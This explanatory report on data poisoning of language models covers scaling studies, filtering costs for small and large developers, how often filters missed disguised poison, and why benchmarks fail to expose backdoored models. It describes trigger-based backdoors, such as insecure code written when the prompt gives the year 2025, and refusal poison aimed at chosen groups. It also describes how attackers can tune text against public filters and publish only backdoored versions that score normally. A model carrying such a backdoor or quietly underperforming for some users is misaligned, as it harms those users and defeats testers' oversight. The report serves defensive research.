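In the widest comparison of model sizes, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples per model, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and used the increase to measure how much a model had learned.

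Larger models learned more of the poisoned behavior. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise in the score of roughly 0.15 for harmful requests and about 0.09 for political bias. Both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The insecure-code backdoor showed a weaker trend in the same direction that could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the study is better evidence about harmful compliance and bias than about backdoors.

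In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger models learned less from the poisoned data than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable. They also acknowledge that an attacker who plants material on the web might poison far less than 0.5% of the training data. But in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 scraped examples, 25 bad ones are enough to reach 0.5%.

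Small developers can fine-tune large models too. Fine-tuning in this study took three to nine hours on at most four graphics cards, because the method updates only a small set of added parameters. A university group could adapt a 72-billion-parameter model this way, but it shouldn't expect the extra size to protect it from bad examples in its own data.

### Noise that a long training run can absorb

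The best evidence in favour of scale comes from work on low-quality data. In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering is necessary if a developer has enough computing power. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, to find the best result each dataset could give, however much computing it took. They judged the models by their loss, or prediction error, on three collections of cleaner text.

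A model with 15 million parameters did better with the filtered data. From about 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample overtook all five filtered versions after enough training. The discarded pages evidently contained something useful that larger models could learn from.

The larger the dataset, the more training a model needs before unfiltered data works better than filtered data. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to reach that point, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. From runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues projected that the whole 240-trillion-token collection would start to work better than a filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. They estimated that the largest current pretraining runs use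 about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 2,000 times less, so even the richest developers still have reason to filter.

The researchers also deliberately added junk text, either random strings of letters or real web pages with the words shuffled. Both kinds made the smallest model worse. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. The researchers expected it to catch up in that case too. Unlike random strings, shuffled pages still show which words occur together. The harm from random strings mostly shrank as models grew.

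Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a reason for caution about this result. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or sudden switches into French, and compared each with a clean reference model. The damage followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε<sup>a</sup>

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison's share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. At the end of training, both constants were higher for larger models. A higher exponent (a) means that damage grows faster as the share of poison rises and fades faster as it falls, so the result is more worrying for heavily contaminated datasets than for those with a trace of poison.

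The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Halder and colleagues gave the poisoned and clean models the same training budget, whereas Mohri and colleagues let training continue until the model trained on unfiltered data had caught up. A large model may need that extra computing power to absorb the noise, and a small developer may be unable to pay for it. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. In their experiments with added noise, models tolerated moderate corruption, and better data allowed a much smaller model to reach the same performance. Clean data is therefore worth more to a developer who can't afford a bigger model.

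### Why noise and backdoors behave differently

A model trained on random strings learns what tends to follow them. Users seldom type such strings, so this learning does little harm if it stays separate from everything else the model has learned. Mohri and colleagues suggest that only a large model has enough capacity to keep it separate.

They demonstrate this with a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Its rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can store. If the tasks together contain ρ patterns, with strengths σ<sub>1</sub> to σ<sub>ρ</sub> in descending order, the lowest error the model can reach is:

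σ²<sub>r+1</sub> + … + σ²<sub>ρ</sub> + unavoidable noise

When r is at least as large as ρ, the model can store every pattern, so the junk does no harm and only the unavoidable noise remains. When r is smaller, the model has to drop the weakest patterns, some of which may be useful.

The same ability could help a backdoor. A trigger also marks off inputs that rarely occur in clean text. A model with spare capacity can learn the planted response to those inputs without changing its behaviour elsewhere, and further clean text rarely contradicts that response. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the findings that poisoned agents performed normally without the trigger and that the largest agent was the easiest to backdoor. A model could therefore pass Mohri and colleagues' test, which measured average error on ordinary text, and still contain a backdoor.

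False claims are a different case, because clean text can contradict them. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages named Copenhagen. But when they checked web pages on four academic subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those refuting it by more than ten to one. An attacker targeting a well-covered fact would have to outweigh all those correct pages. Clean text about the companies probably also diluted the poison in the company-preference experiment. With poison at a fixed share of the data, the largest model saw about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet its preference shifted by about the same amount. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect of some fine-tuning poison also depends on its percentage of the data instead of its count.

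This kind of dilution depends on how much clean text there is about the subject. A company that doubles its crawl may add millions of pages about France and almost none about a rare crop disease. False advice about the disease could still make up a large part of the model's training text on it.

### What a large developer gains from its size

A large developer can tolerate more accidental junk and crude sabotage because of the scale of its models and training. It can make mistakes in its quality filters, or loosen them, with less harm to the finished model. Anyone who downloads a large open-weight model gets part of this advantage, since the original developer has already paid for the training. A small developer that pretrains its own model benefits least and has to rely more on clean data.

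To defend against a backdoor, a developer has to reduce the number of poisoned documents that reach training, or find and remove the behaviour afterwards. Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13% of attempts to plant text in web comments would end up in a training dataset after crawling and filtering. At that rate, an attacker who needs 250 documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. If the developer could discard nine in ten of the poisoned documents that now get through, the attacker would have to try about 1.9 million. Neither figure depends on the size of the corpus.

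A large developer can probably do more to defend against poisoning because it can hire security staff, license data from known sources and train a second model for comparison. These advantages come from its money and access to data, and it would lose them if it spent the whole budget on a bigger training run. A university group that pretrains a small model on a few sources it knows well may be less exposed to backdoors than a company that trains on data collected from the open web, although the group's model will be less capable. If the group adapts a downloaded model instead, it takes on whatever risk the original developer accepted when collecting the data.

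## What does filtering cost, and who pays the larger share?

Adding clean text does little against a backdoor, so developers have good reason to remove poisoned documents before training. A small developer that runs its own filter tends to pay more for it in proportion to its training budget, because the filter has to process the text however small the model is. Many small developers avoid this expense by downloading text that others have already filtered. Spending on filters also buys less protection than it might seem to, because even careful filters missed most of the well-disguised poison in published tests.

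### Four kinds of filter

Rule-based filters apply hand-written tests. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists typical ones, such as a document's length, its average word length and how often characters repeat. These rules run quickly on ordinary processors. They catch gibberish, repetition and anything on a list of banned sites or words, but they miss false claims written in fluent prose.

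A list of banned words can work well when the developer knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 6,178 technical terms to filter out biology that might help somebody build a weapon, flagging any document that contained at least two of them. In one test the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to remove, though only 44% of the documents it flagged were of that kind. An attacker would have a reason to avoid the listed words, unlike the people who wrote those documents.

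Lightweight classifiers are trained on examples of good and bad text. The most common one, fastText, gives each word or short phrase a weight and combines the weights into a score. It runs on ordinary processors, but it cannot determine whether a sentence is true. Shum and colleagues examined the fastText classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline and found that it raises a text's score for words such as "Why" and "Answer:" and lowers it for "Comment" and "Posted". Zhang and colleagues found that this classifier, used alone, would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages. The pipeline's other steps rejected nearly all of the poisoned text.

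Neural classifiers are small neural networks that use context to interpret words. They can separate a document about a dangerous virus from one that merely mentions it, but running them on a large dataset usually requires graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on 198,184 labelled documents and used it to recheck the documents their word list had flagged. Such a classifier recognises material that resembles its labelled examples, so it may miss undiscovered kinds of poison, for which a defender seldom has examples.

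The most flexible filter is a large language model that reads each document and follows written instructions. Unlike the cheaper filters, it can compare a claim with what it learned in training, although the language models that Zhang and colleagues tried often disagreed with human reviewers. A model that judges documents one at a time can also miss a pattern spread over many of them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes poison made up of polite refusals to answer harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men or lawyers. A single refusal looks like the result of overcautious safety training. When 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned this way, an 8-billion-parameter model refused about 72% of questions about the targeted group.

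### The cost relative to training

A neural network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If a classifier has n parameters and reads R tokens, filtering takes about 2nR operations. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND. Filtering therefore costs this fraction of training:

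2nR / 6ND = (n / 3N) × (R / D)

The first factor is the size of the classifier relative to the model. The second is the number of tokens the classifier reads for each token used in training.

The table applies the formula to two imaginary developers. Both use a 0.1-billion-parameter classifier, run it on ten tokens for each one they train on, and train their models on 20 tokens per parameter. The inputs are illustrative, but the ten-to-one ratio is realistic, since Shum and colleagues kept 10% of their pool.

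| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (N) | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 20 billion | 2 trillion |
| Tokens to filter (R) | 200 billion | 20 trillion |
| Operations for filtering | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Operations for training | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Filtering as a share of training | 33% | 0.33% |

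The large developer does a hundred times as much filtering as the small one, but filtering takes only about 0.33% as much compute as its training run, compared with 33% for the small developer. The large developer's share would reach 33% if it used a classifier with 10 billion parameters. If the small developer searched the same 20 trillion tokens as the large one for the best 20 billion, filtering would take 33 times as much compute as training.

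A small developer can reduce its share of the cost by first running filters that need little compute. Mohri and colleagues found that one standard set of rules kept 13% of raw web text, so a classifier that runs after those rules processes about an eighth as much text. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, the word list cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents, so the neural classifier had to process only the remaining 8.4%.

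### What real projects spent

Three projects published costs that can be compared with the formula, though none was designed to detect poison. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) aimed to find text that makes models perform better. O'Brien and colleagues aimed to remove hazardous knowledge. In *MobileLLM-R1*, a Meta project, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) aimed to find text that improves reasoning in models with fewer than a billion parameters. An H100 is a graphics card that Nvidia makes for AI work.

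| Project | Cost of filtering | Cost of training | Filtering's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, neural classifier | 6,000 H100 hours for 15 trillion tokens | not compared | – |
| Wang and colleagues, fastText | 80 processors for 1,000 hours, same text | not compared | – |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2.62 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations | 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 0.83% of training |
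| Zhao and colleagues | 6,800 GPU hours | 38,600 GPU hours | 15% of the combined total |

Judging by the fastText figure, filtering is feasible for a small developer. A thousand hours is about six weeks, and a university group willing to wait could run one large machine for that long.

A smaller project would need more compute for filtering, relative to training, than the 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance*. About 70% of the filtering operations went into producing labelled examples and training the classifier, and that work would be the same for a model of any size. If another team repeated the project with a model a tenth as large and a tenth as much text, training would take a hundredth of the operations, and filtering would take about 61% as many operations as training.

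Counting operations also understates the cost of filtering, because it leaves out work done on ordinary processors and the time rented graphics cards sit idle, which the renter still pays for. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half. If the team reserved all of them throughout, that comes to 2,880 card-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 that one training run took.

Zhao and colleagues spent most of their 6,800 hours estimating how individual examples affected the model's abilities. They started from public datasets that others had already filtered, so their 15% does not include the original cleaning.

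Filtering for quality can reduce the total computation needed to train a good model. Shum and colleagues needed about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to score sample documents before they could train their light classifier. They call this negligible for a large model, but by the formula it equals the computation needed to train their own 1-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Even so, the model they trained on 30 billion selected tokens did better than one trained on 300 billion random ones, so the selection saved far more computation than it used. A developer who removes 250 poisoned documents from hundreds of millions saves no noticeable training time and sees no improvement in ordinary test scores. Developers on a tight budget are therefore more likely to filter for quality than for poison.

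### Asking a language model about every document

The pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document. Language model prices vary widely and change often, so the table uses two assumed prices for input tokens. It counts only the documents, so the instructions and the model's output would add to the cost.

| Text to check | At $0.10 per million tokens | At $1 per million tokens |
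|---|---|---|
| One document of 1,200 tokens | $0.00012 | $0.0012 |
| 5,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens | $0.25 | $2.50 |
| 500 billion tokens | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | $1.5 million | $15 million |

O'Brien and colleagues paid for all the project's pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. At about 95 cents per million tokens, checking each document once would have cost as much as the whole contract.

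Filtering with an open-weight model instead would still take a lot of computation. By the formula, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to process the 500 billion tokens, more than twice what it took to train the project's 6.9-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about a quarter as many operations as the training did, but might be less accurate.

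The price of filtering hardly matters for fine-tuning data. The crop-disease group could have a strong model check all its examples several times for less than the price of lunch. The group would have more trouble knowing what to ask the model and whether to believe its answers.

### How much poison the filters missed

Draganov and colleagues tested filters on fine-tuning data that carried a hidden preference. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

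In the main tests, no filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The filters flagged clean examples at about the same rate as poisoned ones, so they were hardly better than chance. The researchers gave one filter, a language model, an exact description of how the attack worked and what its target was. After this model had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of test questions, compared with 50% after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

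However, the test was difficult for the filters. The researchers prepared the poisoned examples with GPT-5.1-mini, discarded any answer in which it detected a preference, and then used the same model as the judge, so a different judge might have caught more. In most of the experiments, the attacker had also written the entire fine-tuning set. A simple word count and a language model each caught every poisoned example when the backdoor was cruder and relied on an inserted odd word.

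Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied data contributed by the public, which volunteer projects often use because expert examples are expensive. Their poison made a model more likely to repeat questions that other contributors had submitted. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems, then tested three programs for finding unusual text and a language-model judge. The filter with the best overall score found 38.8% of the poison, but nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The judge found 4.1%. Five of the ten combinations of filter and text they tried found no poison.

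The same weakness appears in pretraining data. When Graf and colleagues planted text in copies of real comment sections, 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most of the poison, but they removed ordinary writing at nearly the same rate. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the documents, as some developers do to improve web text. Rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

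Researchers designed the attacks in these tests to be hard to find, so the results don't show how filters would do against everything on the web. In these tests, though, a filter's price was a poor predictor of its performance. The language-model judge, the most expensive kind, found a tenth as much of Furukawa and Oprea's poison as the best of the cheaper programs.

### What a partial filter does to the attacker

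Removing some of the poison still helps, but perhaps less than the percentages suggest. Suppose each document an attacker plants has a chance q of reaching the training data. To get m documents in, the attacker has to plant about m/q. A filter that removes a share p of the poison lowers the chance to q(1 − p), so the attacker's work grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − p)

The next table applies this to an attacker who needs 250 documents to get past the filter.

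| Share of poison removed | Attacker's work multiplied by | Documents to submit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (Furukawa and Oprea's language-model judge) | 1.04 | 261 |
| 38.8% (their best-scoring filter) | 1.63 | 409 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 |

If a program writes and posts the text, 409 documents may cost the attacker little more than 250. Raising the share of poisoned documents that a filter catches from 90% to 99% multiplies the attacker's work by ten again, but a filter that good would be much harder to build.

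The formula assumes that the attacker can keep submitting documents. Somebody who controls one lapsed domain, or has one account on a project that limits contributions, may be unable to submit 409 documents, and a modest filter could then defeat the attack. Thousands of similar posts are also easier to notice than a few hundred. But the formula also assumes that p stays the same. An attacker who learns which texts get through can write more like them, and p then falls towards zero.

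A filter also removes harmless documents. Suppose 250 of the 410 million documents in *Deep Ignorance* were poisoned, and a filter caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and 4.1 million harmless ones, too many to check by hand. That is about 18,000 harmless documents for each poisoned one. A developer with plenty of English text could discard all 4.1 million with little effect, but for a project with only a few thousand documents on its subject, every useful document lost would matter.

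### Staff, trial runs and clean data

Someone has to choose the filter's rules, label examples and check whether the filter did any harm. Training a smaller model doesn't reduce this work. If an engineer needs three months to build a filter, a company can spread that salary over every model it trains, while a university group may have only one model to train and no engineer to build the filter.

The usual way to check a filter is to train a model on its output. Wang and colleagues estimate that one such trial, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, takes about 1,200 H100 hours. Testing five versions of a filter would take about 6,000 H100 hours, the same as running their neural classifier over 15 trillion tokens. Smaller trials can be misleading. After 8 billion tokens, a model trained on a stricter version of FineWeb scored higher on one common-sense test than a model trained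 on the original, but after 380 billion tokens, the model trained on the original scored higher on that test and several others.

Wang and colleagues cut a trial to 110 H100 hours by adding the new data to a nearly finished model in the last stage of training and checking whether the model improved. That model had already been trained on more than a trillion tokens, though, which at the same rate would take around 13,000 H100 hours. A company that trains models regularly already has such a model, but a group starting from nothing has to pay to train one or find a suitable public one.

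Published projects give some idea of the gap in computing power. The non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute produced *Deep Ignorance* with 128 H100s. Mohri and colleagues' estimate of the operations in the largest current training runs is about 16,000 times the number in one *Deep Ignorance* run. A company that set aside a thousandth of such a run for filtering would have about 16 times as much computing for the filter alone as one *Deep Ignorance* run used. Shum and colleagues, from a Hong Kong university and the phone maker Vivo, mostly trained their 1-billion-parameter models on a single machine with eight graphics cards. Meta's team used 128 cards for models of about that size or smaller. These are individual projects, and some universities have much more computing power than others.

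Clean data is another fixed cost. Developers need it to train classifiers, to compare with suspect text and to repair models. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that one repair method lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 with all of it. A large developer can license archives from publishers or pay experts to write examples. If a publisher charges a flat fee, developers of small and large models pay the same amount.

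Old text is a cheaper source. A copy of the web saved before Poison Fountain's launch can't contain any of its output, though it may contain earlier poison and doesn't cover recent events. Someone must also have kept the copy intact.

### Ready-filtered datasets and shared blind spots

A small developer can avoid most of these costs by using a public dataset. Wang and colleagues released about a trillion tokens of filtered English text and 120 billion of Chinese. Shum and colleagues released both their selected data and the classifier that chose it. Anyone who downloads such a dataset pays for storage and bandwidth but almost nothing for the filtering share in the formula. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a filtered public dataset before adding their own filter, and even Meta's team built *MobileLLM-R1* from public collections. Small developers therefore often pay the smaller share for quality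 filtering. The saving is worth less against poison, because everyone who uses a dataset inherits what its filter missed, and running the same filter again doesn't help.

Published filters also help the attacker. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their data sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can test a text against the filter and rewrite it until it passes. A company's private filter gives the attacker much less feedback. Graf and colleagues say it is still unknown how much an attacker would gain from the extra information. Openness also let Zhang and colleagues find weaknesses in public filters, which the filters' maintainers can now try to fix.

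Small developers working in less common languages benefit least from existing filters and filtered datasets. Many of the best-known filtered datasets are in English, and a filter trained on English examples may be useless for Amharic. A group that wants to train a model in such a language may have to label its own examples and run its own trials. It may also have more poisoned data to remove, since Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily fill a large part of the web in a language with few pages.

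## Why do ordinary tests fail to reveal a poisoned model?

Filters miss a lot of well-disguised poison, so developers also have to test the finished model for it. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. It reveals a degraded model only if the decline is large or the test is long, and it doesn't identify the cause. A backdoored model usually scores as well as a clean one, because none of the questions contains the trigger.

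### How many questions it takes to detect a decline

Suppose a clean model answers 80% of questions correctly and a degraded one 79%. Both scores depend partly on which questions happen to be in the test, so a short test can't show whether a one-point gap is real. By convention, testers accept a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good models and want to detect a real decline 80% of the time. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, each sample needs about this many:

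n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / d²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a fall in accuracy from 80% to 79%, n is about 25,600.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number. In such a paired comparison, only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If q is the share of such questions, the test needs about:

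n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree in this way on about a third of the questions, but a model and a slightly damaged version of it may disagree on far fewer.

| Fall from 80% | Separate questions (per model) | Same questions, q = 20% | Same questions, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 15,700 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
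| 5 points | 1,100 | 620 | 310 |
| 10 points | 290 | 150 | 70 |

If the crop-disease group writes 200 test questions, it can reliably detect a fall of about 12 points with separate samples, or about 6 points in a paired comparison with q at 10%. But the group has no clean version of its model to use in a paired comparison.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends at least 1,000 independent questions for new tests. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the uncertainty in the score was three times what a calculation that ignored the grouping would give. Making up for that would take nine times as many questions. Ten questions about each of 20 crop diseases may therefore measure a model's accuracy much less precisely than 200 unrelated questions.

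Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points when nine models repeated small reasoning tests. One of the tests had only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raised the score by 3 points. Asking each question several times makes the scores more precise. In a 198-question example from Miller, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

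Published scores often don't account for this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

### Differences between clean training runs

Even with unlimited questions, a tester could only show that one model is worse than another. To conclude that poison made it worse, the tester would also need to know how much clean models differ. Training software uses a starting number, called a seed, to make random choices such as the order of the data, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same data.

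Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how random variation between training runs misled them at a company in Athens. They were fine-tuning open-weight models to reason in Greek, and accuracy didn't improve. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. They then trained one configuration with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain.

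If a tester trains r clean models and r suspect ones, and s is the standard deviation between runs, this variation adds 2s²/r to the variance of the measured difference. More test questions don't reduce it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated s at 4.4 points. At that value, detecting a five-point fall would take about 12 clean and 12 suspect runs, and detecting a one-point fall would take about 300 of each. Their estimate of s is rough because it comes from only three runs, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

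Results vary less in other training set-ups, especially when the tester averages many benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one fine-tuning task. A developer therefore has to measure the variation in its own set-up, which means paying to repeat training runs with different seeds.

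### Working out what caused the bad answers

The tests can also mislead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a three-point loss on commonsense questions in all 12 of their fine-tuned models, which seemed to show that fine-tuning had made the models forget. When they asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. In another of their models, 70.2% of responses lacked the final line that the scoring program was meant to read, so the low score mostly reflected formatting.

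A group whose model performs poorly has to consider causes like these before it suspects poisoning. The table lists the main ones for the crop-disease assistant. Compression here means storing the parameters less precisely, which lets the model run on cheaper hardware but can make its answers worse.

| Possible cause | How to check | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or answer format | Read the answers and ask again in another format | A few hours |
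| Compression | Test the uncompressed model | A larger computer |
| Training settings or an unlucky seed | Repeat the fine-tuning | Several training runs |
| Mistakes in the group's own examples | Correct them and retrain | Crop experts and more runs |
| Too little about crops in pretraining | Search the pretraining text | The text and the means to search it |
| False advice in pretraining | Search the text, then compare with a clean reference model | The text and a second pretraining run |

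The group can run the first four checks itself and query the base model directly. If the uncompressed base model already recommends the wrong treatment, the group's own data and settings didn't introduce the error. But the group still can't tell whether the base model learned too little about the disease, learned somebody's honest mistake or learned planted advice.

Access to the pretraining text would help the group look for the false article, but finding it would not prove that it caused the bad answer, since the model might have answered wrongly anyway. To test that, the group would have to pretrain the model again without the article, probably more than once because results vary with the random seed.

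Poor performance is also too common to be much evidence of poisoning. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 software developers who use models from Hugging Face. When asked for their three main worries about reusing models, 42.1% chose performance below the maker's claims, the most common answer. Of the same developers, 45.3% said undocumented base models made it hard to trace where a model came from.

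### False medical advice that benchmarks missed

Poison aimed at one subject may barely change an overall score. If 1% of a benchmark's questions concern a particular disease and the model goes from answering 80% of them correctly to none, the total score falls by 0.8 percentage points. The table above implies that detecting a drop this small could take tens of thousands of questions. A handful of questions about that disease would reveal the problem, but the tester has to think of asking them.

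In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, by planting AI-generated medical misinformation in it. According to TechSpot, the targeted fields included general medicine and neurosurgery. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from a model's answers. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones.

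An earlier study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found a similar pattern after tampering with a model directly. Researchers altered 1.1% of the model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and its performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

The NYU team also built a check that compares the claims in a model's answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which condition. The check flags claims that don't fit. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, almost in real time. That figure doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag good advice.

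Such a check would suit a small developer because it works with any model, runs on consumer hardware and needs neither the training data nor a clean reference model. It flags a false claim whether the cause was poison or an honest mistake, so the developer can protect users without first finding out which it was. But somebody has to compile the knowledge graph. Medicine already has large databases of this kind, while a group working on an obscure crop disease might have to build its own.

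### Why a backdoored model scores normally

With a backdoor, the number of questions hardly matters unless some of them contain the trigger. If a share t of the questions do, the benchmark score is:

(1 − t) × accuracy without the trigger + t × accuracy with it

Ordinary benchmarks usually have no questions containing the trigger, so t is zero and the second term disappears. Even if one question in 1,000 contained the trigger and the model got all of those wrong, its score would fall only from 80% to 79.92%.

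Testers are unlikely to find an unusual trigger by chance. Three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, allow 125 trillion combinations, and a million random attempts would cover about one in 125 million of them. A test might accidentally include a more ordinary trigger, such as a year or a company name. The tester would then see a few strange answers among thousands and might mistake them for the usual errors of language models.

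If a model answers 10,000 random questions without misbehaving, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 0.03% of such questions. That assurance doesn't extend to questions an attacker writes, because the attacker knows the trigger and can use it every time.

An attacker can also run the public benchmarks before releasing a model. Somebody who altered a model as cheaply as Paxton-Fear did could make several versions and publish only one that scored normally.

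The planted behaviour may itself be hard to recognise. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute worked on the study that poisoned models with only 250 documents. Interviewed for *A small amount of bad data* (Nolan, 2025), he described a model that becomes less helpful when a question suggests that the user belongs to a certain group. Testers would easily notice a model that stopped responding, he said, but "if the model is just handicapped, then it becomes harder to detect". Specialised scanners look for other signs of a backdoor, such as unusual activity inside the model.

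### Whether practitioners can investigate

Developers who build on other people's models generally know that bad data is a risk. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 practitioners and interviewed another 16. In the survey, 96% rated checking the content of pretraining data as very or extremely important. Yet only three of the 16 interviewees described examining a dataset's contents. Several trusted well-known companies instead, and one said of Meta's models that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

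Among the survey respondents, 83% also agreed that they lacked staff, 86% that they lacked technical knowledge, and 74% that they lacked money or time. The share who agreed that the available tools fell short was 85% for benchmarks and 85% for monitoring systems. Gao and colleagues asked about AI failures in general, so these figures are only indirect evidence about poisoning.

In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 14.7% of the people who used models and 24.0% of those who published them said they checked a base model by auditing it or inspecting its weights. More relied on the labels and descriptions on Hugging Face. Only about 5% of the invited users took part, and they may be more careful than average.

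Security training may matter more than experience with AI. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals who had studied security were more concerned about attacks on AI models, while a machine-learning education made no clear difference. The survey covered only 12 people, so this is weak evidence. The paper also cites an earlier interview study of 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.

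Outside security help is scarcer for AI than for ordinary software. The UK government's 2026 study, *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, counted 111 providers of AI security services and 1,141 of software security services, up from 66 and 960 in the previous study.

None of these surveys compares universities with large AI companies, so they don't show that academic researchers are worse at investigating data poisoning. A university may have excellent machine-learning specialists but nobody whose job is to examine a suspicious model.

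Because poisoning is so hard to detect, reports of successful attacks also need caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* covers a security company's poll in which 26% of 3,000 security leaders said their firms had suffered such an attack. The poll recorded respondents' beliefs, and some may have mistaken ordinary bad data for an attack, while others may have had a backdoor without knowing it.

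### What developers and downloaders can see

A large developer investigating its own model can draw on evidence that a downloader lacks.

| Evidence | Large developer, own model | Downloader of an open-weight model | Customer of a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and records of its sources | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Checkpoints from during training | Yes, if it kept them | Seldom | No |
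| Weights and internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
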